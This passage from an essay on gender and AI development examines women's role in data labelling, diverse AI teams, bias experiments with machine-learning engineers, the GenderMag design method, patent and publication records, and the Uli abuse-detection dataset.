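People have sometimes judged whether a task is skilled by who does it. In *Programmed Inequality* (2017), the historian Mar Hicks describes how women did much of the early work of operating and programming British government computers, which the civil service graded as routine. When officials came to see computers as instruments of policy, they wanted young men with management prospects to run them. In 1959 one experienced woman programmer trained two recruits who had never used a computer. Her employers then made them managers and made her an assistant under them. The job's growing importance explains some of its new status, but the woman who taught it plainly had the skill it required.

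AI companies now treat much data work as routine. Data workers draw boxes around objects in photographs, label messages as abusive or harmless, compare two answers from a chatbot, write example answers for it to imitate, and screen violent or sexual material. Women do about half of this work in the United States, but their share elsewhere is harder to determine because companies outsource much of it through subcontractors and online platforms.

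Many people do this work by the hour and without steady employment. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) reports a survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America union and the campaign group TechEquity. It found median pay of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 over a full year, which is less than half the median pay in American job listings for annotators. Because the union wants to organise these workers and the respondents were not a random sample, the survey is better evidence that such conditions exist than of how common they are.

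Data labellers do not usually write the rules they apply. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two image-labelling companies, one in Argentina and one in Bulgaria. They found that the categories came from clients and reached the workers through managers, and that most people in the chain took this for granted. Earlier researchers had often blamed biased labels on the prejudices of individual workers. Workers could object to a category that made no sense to them, but the client's interpretation normally prevailed. Ruth, the patient in the symptom-chatbot example, was also subject to someone else's categories when the labelling guide reserved "call an ambulance" for crushing pain.

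The people who control the work also get most of the credit. Research papers and product announcements name scientists and engineers but mention data labellers only as a group, if at all. Confidentiality agreements often prevent data workers from describing what they did, even to a future employer, and the client normally owns the labels.

All this supports the complaint that companies treat data workers' knowledge as raw material. To decide whether a message is a threat or a joke, a worker may need to know the slang of a particular town and how men there talk to women, but the labelling screen records only "threat", not the worker's reasons. Forsythe's experts at least had an engineer who asked them why in person, so they had more opportunity to be informants than a data worker who can only press one of three buttons.

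The description is unfair to some of this work, however. Drawing a box round a lorry takes care, but the worker has little to say about what a lorry is. Shared rules are also useful, because a model cannot learn from labels that mean something different to each worker. Some companies pay doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and criticise answers, and ask for their reasons. Others revise their guides when workers report cases the guides do not cover. A worker whose report changes the guide has helped decide what a category means, so she is a knowledge contributor, at least for that decision.

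Some wrongs in data work are probably also not epistemic. A worker who earns $15 an hour and spends unpaid time waiting for tasks has a complaint about pay, which would remain even if the company asked her opinion every day. Where equal numbers of men and women do the work, the treatment of data workers does not by itself wrong women in particular.

### Four AI teams in one company

The field studies so far describe people who had little say. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, asked members of diverse AI teams how that diversity had affected their work. The teams came from four projects at a software company that operates in Brazil and Portugal: a sign language translator, computer models of equipment for an oil and gas company, a language-model project for education, and face recognition for a cosmetics company.

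Twenty-five people (16 men, 8 women and 1 non-binary person) took part in June and July 2024. Ten were data scientists, and the others included designers, testers and programmers. Three who could not attend an interview filled in a questionnaire instead. The researchers grouped similar statements until new interviews added nothing further, and identified six roles for diversity.

| Role of diversity | What participants described |
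|---|---|
| Different perspectives expose bias | A deaf colleague led a team to rethink how people would interact with the system |
| Empathy | Colleagues from other backgrounds made developers think about users' lives as well as deadlines |
| Action against systemic discrimination | Teams without racial and cultural diversity can be slow to notice that a vision system reads dark skin badly |
| Fairer decisions | A team that planned early to include people with reduced mobility or visible conditions got fairer training data |
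| Combined expertise | A team revised its data set to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin |
| A safeguard against bias | Without real diversity, even a formal ethics review can become superficial |

De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that the roles overlap a good deal. The cases about deaf people and people with vitiligo fit the theory of standpoint expertise well, since few hearing developers know how a signed conversation goes wrong, though these cases concern disability and skin rather than gender. Two participants said that mixed-gender teams had exposed assumptions based on men's experience, but the researchers had too little evidence to examine gender separately.

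Many of the statements are also general predictions. One participant said that an all-white team might have nobody sensitive enough to notice racial bias. This is plausible, but it does not describe an event in any of the four projects, and someone who had never worked on a mixed team could have said it.

The setting encouraged favourable answers, because participants knew that the subject was fairness and were not anonymous to the interviewers. None reported conflict, although other researchers have found communication problems and tension in mixed software teams. De Souza Santos and colleagues suggest that participants may have given the answers that sounded most acceptable. The published account also gives 4 hours and 49 minutes of recordings, but 22 live interviews of at least 23 minutes each would total more than 8 hours, and the discrepancy is not explained.

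Even frank answers could not show that the products changed, because the researchers had no similar project with a uniform team for comparison and did not compare the systems before and after someone raised an objection. People are also poor judges of their own designs. In 1993 the founders of the Digital City would have sincerely told an interviewer that they were building something for everybody. Rommes and colleagues could see that they were not because they compared the founders' intentions with the menus, the manual and the survey of users.

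Some of the Brazilian and Portuguese claims can be checked in the same way. The data set would show whether images of people with vitiligo were added, and the team's records may show who asked for them and whether that person had the condition, knew someone who did, or had only read about the problem.

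## Experiments on teams and design methods

An experiment can change one part of a project, such as the data, the instructions or the people, and keep the rest the same, which none of the field studies could do. The best-known experiment on bias in AI tested, among other things, whether women write less biased programs than men.

### One task for four hundred engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict a person's maths test score from the kind of facts that appear on a job application. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people, about 8.2 million predictions in all. The researchers already had those people's real scores from an OECD survey of adult skills.

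About four in five of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a research university and did the task as graded homework. The others were freelancers, with almost four years' experience on average. Women made up 29 percent.

The researchers randomly put each engineer in one of four groups:

| Training data | Extra help |
|---|---|
| Skewed | None |
| Representative | None |
| Skewed | A reminder that the data might be biased |
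| Skewed | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting skewed samples |

According to Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) registered trial plan, the skewed data came from people who fit social stereotypes about who is good at maths. A program trained on this data would underestimate how well women in general do at maths. Within each group, the researchers also varied how much the engineers stood to gain from accurate predictions.

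They measured bias by comparing the predictions with the real scores and by running an audit, in which a program received the same person twice with only the gender changed. If it predicted 268 for the man and 260 for the woman, the 8-point difference could only come from gender. The audit alone would miss some bias, because a program that ignores the gender column can still predict lower scores for women based on something correlated with gender, such as having worked as a nurse. Comparing predictions with real scores can catch this.

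Most of the bias came from the skewed data. Engineers with representative data wrote less biased programs, and about a third of that benefit came from their spending more hours on the task and responding more to the incentives, presumably because an extra hour's work achieves more with good data. MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy, highlighted this finding in its summary of a talk by Cowgill.

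The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing their scatter rather than their bias. The guide worked for engineers who understood it. Most of them did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased programs than men. They also found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by members of ethnic minorities, or by engineers who showed little bias on a test of how readily people associate men with careers. Stinson and Vlaad cite this experiment in their account of standpoints.

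About 116 of the 400 participants (29 percent) were women, or roughly 29 in each group, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. More importantly, the researchers had already decided the program's purpose, what it would predict, which records the engineers could use and how to test the result, so the engineers controlled only the training step. A woman who thought a maths test was a poor measure of what an employer needs could not act on that opinion. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that women given a fixed task don't produce fairer code just because they are women, but little about what happens when women help to set the task.

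The study's press coverage and publication status also call for some caution. VentureBeat reported that white men were the worst at reducing bias, then corrected its article because it had misread the paper, but the page's web address still contains the mistaken claim. An academic CV that Cowgill posted in about 2023 lists the study as a working paper whose conference version was only an abstract, so three years later it had not appeared in a journal.

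### Why a mixed pair can be more accurate

Cowgill and colleagues did find one advantage in mixing men and women. Programs by different men tended to make the same mistakes about the same people, while a man's program and a woman's made less similar mistakes. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's was therefore more accurate than averaging two men's.

The arithmetic shows how this can happen without either person being better at the task. Call the errors of two programs *e*₁ and *e*₂. Suppose that each has variance *V*, which measures how widely the errors scatter, and that the two have correlation *r*, which is 1 when they always go wrong together and 0 when one's errors tell you nothing about the other's. The variance of the average is

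(*V* + *V* + 2*rV*) / 4 = *V*(1 + *r*) / 2.

If *V* is 100, a typical error is about 10 points. If two men's errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a variance of 100 × 1.8 / 2 = 90. If a man's and a woman's errors have a correlation of 0.4, the variance is 100 × 1.4 / 2 = 70. These correlations are invented, but for any fixed *V*, a lower correlation gives a lower variance.

The same reasoning extends to larger groups. Suppose any two people of the same sex have a correlation of 0.8 and any man and woman have 0.4:

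| Whose predictions go into the average | Variance |
|---|---|
| One engineer | 100 |
| Two men | 90 |
| Ten men | 82 |
| One man and one woman | 70 |
| Five men and five women | 62 |

With these numbers, one man and one woman do better than ten men. Adding more men can never bring the variance below 80, because they share most of their mistakes.

Averaging does not, however, reduce a bias that everyone shares. If both programs also predict women's scores 5 points too low on average, their combined prediction will be 5 points too low on average as well. The average squared error for women is the variance plus the square of the bias, so it falls from 100 + 25 = 125 for one engineer to 70 + 25 = 95 for the mixed pair, and the 25 remains however many people join. The main source of bias in the experiment was skewed data, which every engineer in three of the four groups had to use, so mixing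 the sexes would make those predictions less erratic but would not make them fair to women.

The researchers also did not have men and women work together, but combined finished programs that people had written alone. A real team writes one program, and if the lead engineer's habits prevail, there are no independent errors left to average. A company could also get part of the benefit by combining programs that two men had built by different methods, since the benefit comes from the difference between the errors, as in Hong and Page's model. The public part of the 2019 plan included a comparison of men's and women's programs but did not mention correlated errors, so this result needs replication more than the others do.

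### Student pairs and a loan system

A newer experiment had people work together, and on an earlier stage of development. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) put 54 software students into 27 random pairs and asked each pair to plan an AI system for approving loans. The pairs scored 24 proposed features from 1 (do not build) to 4 (build now). Three reviewers had agreed beforehand that eight of the features promoted fairness, eight put it at risk and eight were neutral. One risky feature would flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny, and one that promoted fairness would look for other evidence about customers with a short credit history.

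The study compared pairs by sexual orientation, so it applies to women only by analogy. After the task, the students filled in an anonymous form about themselves. Thirteen pairs included at least one LGBTQ student, and in 14 both students were heterosexual.

| Average per pair | At least one LGBTQ student | Both heterosexual |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected outright (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
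| Risky features given a middling score (of 8) | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fair features put first plus risky ones rejected (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |

Magalhães and colleagues conclude that the LGBTQ-diverse pairs were more alert to unfairness, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. Those pairs rejected about one more risky feature outright, though they also gave top priority to fewer of the fair ones, and the combined scores differ by less than half a feature out of 16. By subtraction, both kinds of pair gave top priority to about 1.4 or 1.5 of the eight risky features. Heterosexual pairs more often gave a risky feature a 2 or a 3 where the LGBTQ-diverse pairs gave it a 1. That could matter in a real project, where a feature with a middling score may still get built.

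The written comments were consistent with this result. Pairs with an LGBTQ member often wrote about inclusion, which no heterosexual pair mentioned explicitly. Heterosexual pairs wrote more about profit and what the project needed. Both groups said they had rejected discriminatory features.

The sample was too small for statistical tests, and Magalhães and colleagues don't claim that the result generalises. They chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation after seeing that it divided them almost evenly. Other differences, such as gender and race, were spread unevenly and could account for part of the gap. A pair counted as diverse if either student was LGBTQ, so the scores might reflect what those students would have chosen alone rather than an effect of working in a mixed pair. Separating the two would require comparing mixed pairs with pairs in which both students are LGBTQ. The researchers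 say they will study gender next.

The experiment is useful to the argument about women mainly for its method. Unlike Cowgill's engineers, these students had some say in what the system would do, but they could not add their own features or ask whether a bank should use such a system at all.

### Improving the product without changing the team

Some researchers have changed how a team works and left its members alone. The most studied procedure is GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, which Margaret Burnett and her colleagues at Oregon State University developed to find features of software that serve women less well than men. It relies on research into five ways in which people differ when they use unfamiliar technology:

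- whether they avoid risk or tolerate it
- how confident they are with computers
- whether they want to get a task done or enjoy the technology for its own sake
- whether they gather all the information first or act on the first promising piece
- whether they learn step by step or by tinkering

The team imagines a user called Abi, who avoids risk, has less confidence than her peers, wants to finish a task, reads everything first and learns step by step. It then goes through the software one action at a time, asking whether Abi would have this goal in mind, know what to do, and be able to tell afterwards that it had worked. If any answer is no because of one of her five traits, the team has found an "inclusivity bug". A second imaginary user, Tim, has the opposite traits, and a third, Pat, has a mixture.

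Abi's traits are more common among women, but many men share them. In one sample of students, 67 percent of the women and 43 percent of the men were more like Abi than Tim. Abi can be Abigail or Abishek, and *How to Debug Inclusivity Bugs?* (2022) explains that a team may change the character's age, photograph or pronouns but not the five traits. The method therefore doesn't assume that all women think alike, and a redesign for Abi should also help many men.

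The procedure finds faults. *Designing for Cognitive Diversity* (2023) reports 12 in GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *"Over-the-Hood" AI Inclusivity Bugs* (Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues, 2025), a field study of three teams building AI products, reports 83 faults in what the AI told its users, and the teams' fixes covered 47 of them. The teams had nine men and four women in all. One team made a tool that tells grape growers when frost is likely to kill part of their crop, and a grower with little mathematics might not know what to do with its graph. These faults are only predictions, however, because the team is guessing what an imaginary person would do, so finding out whether the fixes help requires real users.

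Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, compared two versions of a program that explains the moves of an AI player in a larger form of noughts and crosses. Four men and one woman had built the program, reviewed it from the perspective of a persona called Abi, and made 13 changes. One change showed the exact probabilities the AI estimated for winning, losing or drawing from any square, and another listed the five moves it rated highest. The researchers randomly assigned 17 laboratory sessions to the old or the new version. The 69 participants, who had never studied AI, watched three games, predicted the AI's moves and described how it played.

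People who used the new version understood the AI better, with an average score of 129 for describing it, compared with 109 with the old version. Women gained most, rising from 99 to 128, while men's improvement was too small to be statistically reliable. The median woman scored 44 points below the median man with the old version and 24 points below with the new one.

The new version did not help people predict the AI's next move, and may have made them slightly worse at it. The list of the AI's top moves came from its previous turn, and the opponent's reply sometimes made it out of date. Before one move, 20 of the 34 people with the old version predicted the right square, but only 8 of the 35 with the new version did, because many picked from the list. A change that makes a system easier to understand can also lead people to trust it too much, and here that included the group the change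 was meant to help.

The evidence for the gain in understanding is not very secure. Hamid and colleagues used a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and got a p-value of 0.049. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, would have given about 0.098, above the usual limit of 0.05. The result for women would still be below that limit, at about 0.03. The researchers did not test whether the narrowing of the gap between men and women could be due to chance. Burnett, who helped create GenderMag, was one of the researchers.

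The largest test took place at Google, where programmers check each other's changes before these go into a product. Many of them had never noticed a feature of the checking tool called "Suggest Edit". In *GenderMag Improves Discoverability in the Field, Especially for Women*, Murphy-Hill, Elizondo and colleagues (2024) studied what happened after a team redesigned the feature with GenderMag. At any given time, both men and women using the new version were 2.4 times as likely to discover the feature as men using the old one. Women's own improvement was larger, because they had been less likely than men to find the feature before. According to the paper's abstract, the study used five years of records and covered tens of thousands of users, whereas earlier evidence for the method came from small laboratory studies.

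This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial. People had several years to hear about the feature from colleagues, which may explain some of the rise. Word of mouth is a weaker explanation for women catching up with men, unless it reached women faster.

Together, these studies show that a team can remove some faults that affect women more than men without recruiting any women. The women whose habits went into Abi provided information for the procedure but had no part in its decisions.

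GenderMag also finds only the faults that follow from Abi's five traits. If the makers of the symptom chatbot used it, they might learn that a cautious user wants to know why the program asks about her arm. They would not learn that some heart attacks feel like pressure between the shoulder blades, because Abi's traits don't include a medical history. The team also chooses Abi's task and, under the procedure, assumes that it is worth doing.

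### Experiments on the mix of men and women

Randomised studies that vary the proportion of women on software or AI teams are hard to find. One practical reason is that there are few women to assign to the teams. At the University of Seville, about 11 percent of software engineering students are women, according to *Exploring Gender Bias in Remote Pair Programming among Software Engineering Students* (2023). In a class of 100 with that proportion, a researcher could form at most 11 pairs that include a woman, and the other 39 would be all men.

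That study looked at a related question, whether students treat a programming partner differently because of gender. The students worked remotely and did not know that they had the same partner throughout. But the two groups the researchers compared had only 15 women among 88 students, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

Other studies compare teams that formed without random assignment. *Gender Influence on Student Teams' Online Communication in Software Engineering Education* (2025) followed eight student teams that contributed to real open-source programs. The only all-women team asked for help more and showed more leadership than the others, but one team is too few to tell whether its members' sex or their personalities explain this. The literature review in *The Perception and Impact of Non-inclusive Language in Software Artifacts* (2026) mentions a moderate positive correlation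 between gender diversity and results in student projects, and a friendlier atmosphere in mixed teams. Either could arise because better-run teams attract more women. None of these studies measured whether the software embedded different assumptions about its users.

Researchers could run a better experiment by hiring freelancers, assigning them at random to all-male, mixed and all-female teams, and letting some of the teams choose what to predict and which errors to count. They could then test the finished products on women and men separately. Hiring freelancers would avoid the shortage in any one classroom, though it would cost much more than setting homework.

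### Authority and company incentives

Even that experiment would leave out much of what happens in a company. The student pairs worked for about an hour and the game players for two, and nobody in either study had a boss. A pair that rejected the feature about low-income neighbourhoods did not have to defend the decision to a sales director or worry about promotion.

The rewards in these tasks can also differ from those in a company. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua planned to grade every program on representative data, including those trained on skewed data, so an engineer who corrected the skew would earn a better mark. Companies often test a program on held-back records from the same source as the training data. If the women in those records score 5 points lower than women in general, a program that is right about women in general will look 5 points too generous, and the engineer who fixed the problem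 will appear to have made the program worse.

Authority is even harder to reproduce in a laboratory, but other evidence suggests that colleagues do not always judge women's technical work on its merits. Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2023), in *Does Better Information Reduce Gender Discrimination in the Technology Industry?*, analysed 60,000 practice interviews on a website for software engineers. Interviewers rated women's code and problem solving below men's even when an automated test gave them equal scores. The test may overlook qualities that a person notices, such as clear explanation, so prejudice may not explain the whole gap. The researchers also ran two field experiments that varied what evaluators could see, and concluded that personal interaction affects how much gender bias appears. Colleagues who underrate a woman's work in this way are not treating her as an epistemic peer,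 even if she attends their meetings.

Records from Google suggest how such judgements could affect who has a say. Women there carry out about 25 percent fewer code reviews than men, according to *Systemic Gender Inequities in Who Reviews Code*. Reviewers have a small amount of authority because they can object to a change before it goes into the product. Part of the difference arises because programmers tend to choose men as reviewers, and software that recommends reviewers then amplifies the habit. An hour-long task with a new partner would not show this imbalance, because it builds up over many small choices.

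In "The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism", Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about fairness in AI. Those who read that algorithmic bias is inescapable tended to abandon the AI and return to human review, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities and engineers could have improved it further. Arguments that compared the AI with existing practice had the opposite effect. A woman who persuades managers that a system is biased may get it cancelled when she wanted it repaired, and women may be worse off if the human reviewers who replace it are more biased.

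## Patent and publication records

Patents and research papers show what thousands of people chose to work on over decades, under real employers and budgets that an hour-long experiment cannot reproduce. The best-known study of this kind, *Who do we invent for?* (Koning, Samila and Ferguson, 2021), concerns medicine rather than AI. It examined how the sex of inventors related to the subject of their inventions in US biomedical patents filed from 1976 through 2010.

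### Women's inventions and women's health

In The Conversation's *Too few women get to invent*, Koning explains how the team sorted 441,504 patents. They ran each patent's title, abstract and opening summary through the Medical Text Indexer, software from the US National Library of Medicine that labels medical writing by subject. Its labels include "Female" and "Male", for work on the organs, diseases or bodily processes of one sex.

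Koning and colleagues found that all-women inventor teams were 35 percent more likely than all-men teams to focus on women's health. Teams made up mostly of women also tended to focus on women's needs in all 35 years studied. Teams made up mostly of men produced hundreds more inventions for men than for women in 34 of those years.

The 35 percent is a relative difference. About 13 percent of all patents had the "Female" label, so if the rate for men's teams was 12 in 100, the rate for women's teams was about 16 in 100. Men's teams also held more patents, 373,774 against 56,286, according to the World Economic Forum's *A lack of female scientists means fewer medical treatments for women* (2022). At those rates, men's teams would have produced about 45,000 of the inventions for women and women's teams about 9,000.

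Koning estimates that if men and women had invented in equal numbers, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions focused on women, or 12 percent more. This assumes that the additional women would have chosen the same kinds of problems as the women who did invent. The link between women inventors and women's health was strongest in 1976–1985, when few women became inventors and many topics were still unexplored. If the women who started inventing later chose problems more like those men chose, the estimate of 6,500 is too high.

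### Women in different fields, or different choices within a field

Koning, Samila and Ferguson's earlier draft, *Female Inventors and Inventions* (2019), contains their fullest discussion of whether women simply go into different branches of medicine. Its percentages differ somewhat from those in the final article. They compared patents from the same year, in the same technical category and with the same team size. With all the patents pooled, women inventors seemed less likely than men to work on women's health, but within categories they were more likely to. Women were scarcer among inventors of surgical instruments, where patents about women's health must have been more common.

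They then compared patents on the same disease, sorting diseases into increasingly narrow groups. The broadest division had 25 groups, one of which covered all cancers. The narrowest had 1,571 and separated atrial fibrillation from atrial flutter, two heart rhythm disorders. The gap shrank by at most a third, so most of it lay between people working on the same narrow condition. For example, one diabetes researcher might study the form that occurs in pregnancy while another does not.

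Wording could explain part of the remaining difference. The software analyzes only the text, so an inventor who mentions women patients in her summary may get the "Female" label even if her device is no different from a man's. One measure in the draft is less open to this problem because it uses figures on how many women and men develop each disease. Patents with a woman inventor targeted diseases with about 8 percent more new cases among women, and the corresponding figure for men was too small to be statistically reliable.

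Whether a woman led the team also mattered. Koning and colleagues treated the first person named on a patent as the leader, which is only an approximation. A woman in that position raised the chance of a "Female" label by about 27 percent, and a woman elsewhere on the team raised it by 14 percent. Their next paper, *Inventor Gender and the Direction of Invention* (2020), looked at whole research areas. Where women's share of inventors was 10 percentage points higher, the share of patents focused on women was 1.2 percentage points higher, but only because of teams that women led. Having more women in supporting roles, who may know just as much but seldom choose the project, made no difference.

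Editors also influence what others work on. *Designing Gender-Balanced Evaluation Committees with AI* cites research by Funk and colleagues (2025), who found that female editors of economics journals publish papers on different topics than male editors do, and that the papers are of equal quality.

In the draft, Koning and colleagues also attribute nearly half of the rise in female-focused patents since the 1970s to women inventors, but this seems to rest on a mistake. They found that 1 percent more women leading patents goes with 0.076 percent more female-focused patents, then multiplied 0.076 by a rise of 25 percentage points, as if points were percent. The share of patents with a woman inventor nearly tripled, from about 12 to 35 percent. By their own figure, that would produce only 8 or 9 percent more female-focused patents, about a fifth of the rise.

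Koning and colleagues do not claim to have proved that women's presence caused the difference. Some women may have become inventors because they already cared about women's health, and managers may have steered others towards it. To rule out these explanations, the researchers would need a sudden change in the number of women inventors that was unrelated to demand for women's health research.

### When universities admitted women

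Between 1960 and 1990, 76 all-male American universities began to admit women, mostly because applications and student quality were falling, not because of their professors' research interests. In *Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research*, Truffa and Wong (2025) used the different dates of these decisions to separate their effect from the spread of feminism in the same decades. Three to six years after a university admitted women, its researchers were publishing 44 percent more papers on gender, identified by keywords in titles and abstracts.

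Most of these researchers were men. According to the 2024 working paper, men made up 88 percent of researchers before the change, and changes in the faculty's ratio of men to women explain only 6 percent of the increase. Researchers who were already at the university increased their research output on gender by 57 percent a year. Truffa and Wong find signs that women's arrival had this effect in three ways. Universities offered more courses on gender, which may have given professors ideas. Men wrote more papers with women colleagues. In psychology, the increase was concentrated in experiments, which commonly use undergraduates as subjects.

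The new students were partly just sources of information for the experimental psychologists, yet the research still changed. This supports the view that women's presence affects which questions people ask, but weakens the claim that women must make the decisions. It also fits poorly with the patent result, in which only women leaders made a difference across a research area. Perhaps professors are freer than company inventors to follow up an idea from someone junior.

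Having more women in a group can also make men less likely to study gender. In *Peers Matter*, Dai and Xia (2024) studied 93,790 American doctoral theses in biology and healthcare, using year-to-year changes in the proportion of women in each programme that were partly due to chance. When the proportion was 10 percentage points higher, women in that year's group were 0.68 points more likely to write a thesis related to gender, and men were 0.18 points less likely. Dai and Xia think the men avoided competing with women on subjects the women knew better, since the effect was stronger where prominent women scientists already worked on those subjects. Truffa and Wong may have found the reverse because undergraduates don't compete with professors for research topics.

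One weakness is that Dai and Xia grouped students by the year they finished. A programme cannot control exactly how many women start in a given year, but the time a student takes to finish may depend on her topic.

### Who writes AI papers

Like the job counts, studies of AI papers usually infer people's sex from first names. *Voices of Her* (2023), by Ding, Liu and colleagues, classified a name as a woman's or a man's only if more than 95 percent of the people with that name in its reference records were of that sex. This rule left half of the 78,066 AI researchers it studied unclassified. Many Chinese names, for example, no longer indicate gender when written in the Roman alphabet. *Gender Diversity in AI Research*, by the British innovation foundation Nesta, excluded China for this reason, although China is one of the leading countries in the field.

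Leaving out scientists whose gender software cannot classify may not change the result much. Researchers looked up 238 such scientists for *The Tilted Playing Field for Women in Science* (2026) and found that 16 percent were women, compared with 15 percent of those the software could classify. The check covered only prolific scientists at 25 leading institutions, not beginners.

Looser methods misclassify some people's gender but can still give a reasonable total. *Gender-Specific Patterns in the Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem* (Hajibabaei, Schiffauerova and Ebadi, 2022) describes a hand check of 1,000 of its software's gender guesses, which were right for 94 percent of women and 98 percent of men. Because the data include more men, the errors nearly cancel, and the true share of women would be about 27 percent rather than the 26.6 percent counted.

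The newest count, *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), covers Brazil's main AI conference and uses a language model to guess first authors' sex from their given names. An older count, *An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020), covers ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

| Women's share | People counted | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | First authors at BRACIS | 2025 | *Eleven Years of BRACIS* |
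| 13.9% | First authors at BRACIS | 2015–2025 | *Eleven Years of BRACIS* |
| 18.0% | AI researchers with at least 100 citations | Published 2023 | Ding and colleagues |
| 10.6% | First authors at ICLR | 2020 | *An Open Review of OpenReview* |
| 26.6% | Authors of publications that mention AI, machine learning or deep learning | 2000–2019 | Hajibabaei and colleagues |
| 13.8% | Authors of AI preprints | Collected 2019 | Nesta |

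The last three rows are historical, and the figures do not form a trend. Figures for a small conference also vary widely from year to year. Women were 21.8 percent of first authors at BRACIS in 2023 and 8.2 percent the year before, a difference of only 12 people. The 26.6 percent figure is high, probably because the search also included papers from medicine and other fields that apply AI. In Nesta's data, about 35 percent of AI papers in biology in 2018 had at least one woman author, compared with about 25 percent in machine learning.

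In 2020, ICLR accepted 23.5 percent of papers with a woman as first author and 27.1 percent of those with a man. Publication records also leave out people who did some of the work. *Dissecting the gender divide* (2025), which covers science in general, compares people named as authors with people thanked in the acknowledgments. Among those who helped with investigation and analysis, 88 percent of men and 86 percent of women were named as authors. This gap in authorship is far too small to explain women's low share of AI papers.

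The last author listed on a paper is usually a senior researcher. Ding and colleagues found that about 36 percent of first authors were women when the last author was a woman, compared with about 18 percent when the last author was a man. Senior women may recruit more women, or women at both levels may work in the branches of AI where women are more common.

Mixed teams also tend to get more citations. Zhang, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?*, found this in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They put the best mix at 5 to 15 percent of one sex, which is only possible in teams of at least seven. Citations measure other researchers' interest in a paper, not whether its assumptions suit the people who will use the technology.

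### Do women's papers address social effects more often?

AI papers by women probably differ in subject from those by men, though the evidence is weaker than the patent study. Nesta compared the vocabulary of AI papers that had at least one woman author with that of papers by men alone. Among British papers on the social side of computing in 2012 and 2015, terms distinctive of papers with a woman author included "fairness", "mental", "health" and "gender". But Nesta tested many combinations of subject, country and year, so some differences would appear by chance, and it reports clear differences for only some combinations. In Ding and colleagues' data, abstracts by women first authors used words such as "her" and "women" 44 percent more often, but these words appeared only about once or twice per hundred abstracts.

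In *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, Tint (2026) took the 50 most prominent authors in each of 15 natural language processing topics and looked up their profiles and pronouns instead of guessing gender from names. Women were 34 percent of the leading authors on fairness, bias and ethics, and 18 percent on the other topics, such as machine translation and language models. Many women may choose to work on fairness because they have experienced unfairness. Tint suspects that some also choose it because the rest of the field is less welcoming and has fewer female role models, but the counts cannot distinguish between these reasons.

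If he is right, women have the most influence in the part of the field that examines systems for harm and the least in the parts where people build them. A fairness researcher can show that a translation program refers to women doctors as men, but somebody else usually decides whether to change the program.

Training might also explain women's choice of subject, if women in AI come from the social sciences or humanities more often than men do. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) sorted AI papers by their authors' fields. Questions about society were central to 35 percent of papers by teams that included social scientists or humanists, but to only 8 percent of papers by computer scientists alone. None of these studies compared men and women with the same training.

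Gender differences also exist within disciplines. Thelwall, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Gender differences in research areas, methods and topics*, compared the words in articles by American men and women across 285 narrow fields. Women more often used exploratory and interview-based methods, and men more often used statistics. Thelwall and colleagues say their method cannot show why.

Research is harder to trace after publication. British universities submit case studies of research that has had an effect outside academia. *Gender and the Production of Research Impact* (2026) reports that women were 38 percent of the authors behind these case studies, compared with 34 percent of authors on the research papers that universities submitted. These figures cover every field, and universities choose which cases to send.

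### From the problem to the product

A patent's subject label shows which problem the inventor worked on but shows little about how the invention treats its users. A patent for a symptom checker for women's heart attacks would probably get the "Female" label even if the program asked only about crushing pain and pain in the left arm. Likewise, a paper with "fairness" in its abstract may measure fairness in a way that the people concerned would reject.

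Koning writes that women are more likely to test whether an invention affects men and women differently, for example whether a drug has worse side effects in women. Testing is one of the steps at which assumptions about users enter a design, so this claim bears on the norms embedded in a product more directly than any count of topics.

However, the patent results may not carry over to AI. Koning and colleagues limit their argument to inventions for the human body, where physical differences between the sexes matter most. A program that screens job applicants is nominally for everyone, so a label on its patent would not show whose working life its makers had in mind.

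## Projects in which women defined the problem

Unlike counts of patents and papers, reports on single projects can show who proposed a category, what the developers did about it and who runs the finished system. In three well-documented cases, women working mostly outside the big technology companies defined the problem.

### Uli: what counts as abuse

Uli is a browser tool for people who receive abuse on social media in India. It can hide abusive posts, blank out listed words and save posts to an archive. In *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) describe how they made the data for Uli's machine-learning abuse detector.

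Work on Uli began with interviews and group discussions with more than thirty activists and researchers who work on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Participants accepted a model that would hide some harmless posts in order to catch certain kinds of speech, such as hate speech. They accepted these errors because Uli hides a post only from the person who installed the tool, while a platform that deletes a harmless post silences its writer. They also wanted the model to catch abuse that the platforms' own rules allow.

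Four members of the project team, all of marginalised genders, then spent three months labelling batches of Twitter posts. They started with detailed categories, such as threats, sarcasm and body shaming, but cut these down because the activists who would label the remaining posts had other jobs. This left two questions, whether a post was gendered abuse and whether its language was explicit or aggressive.

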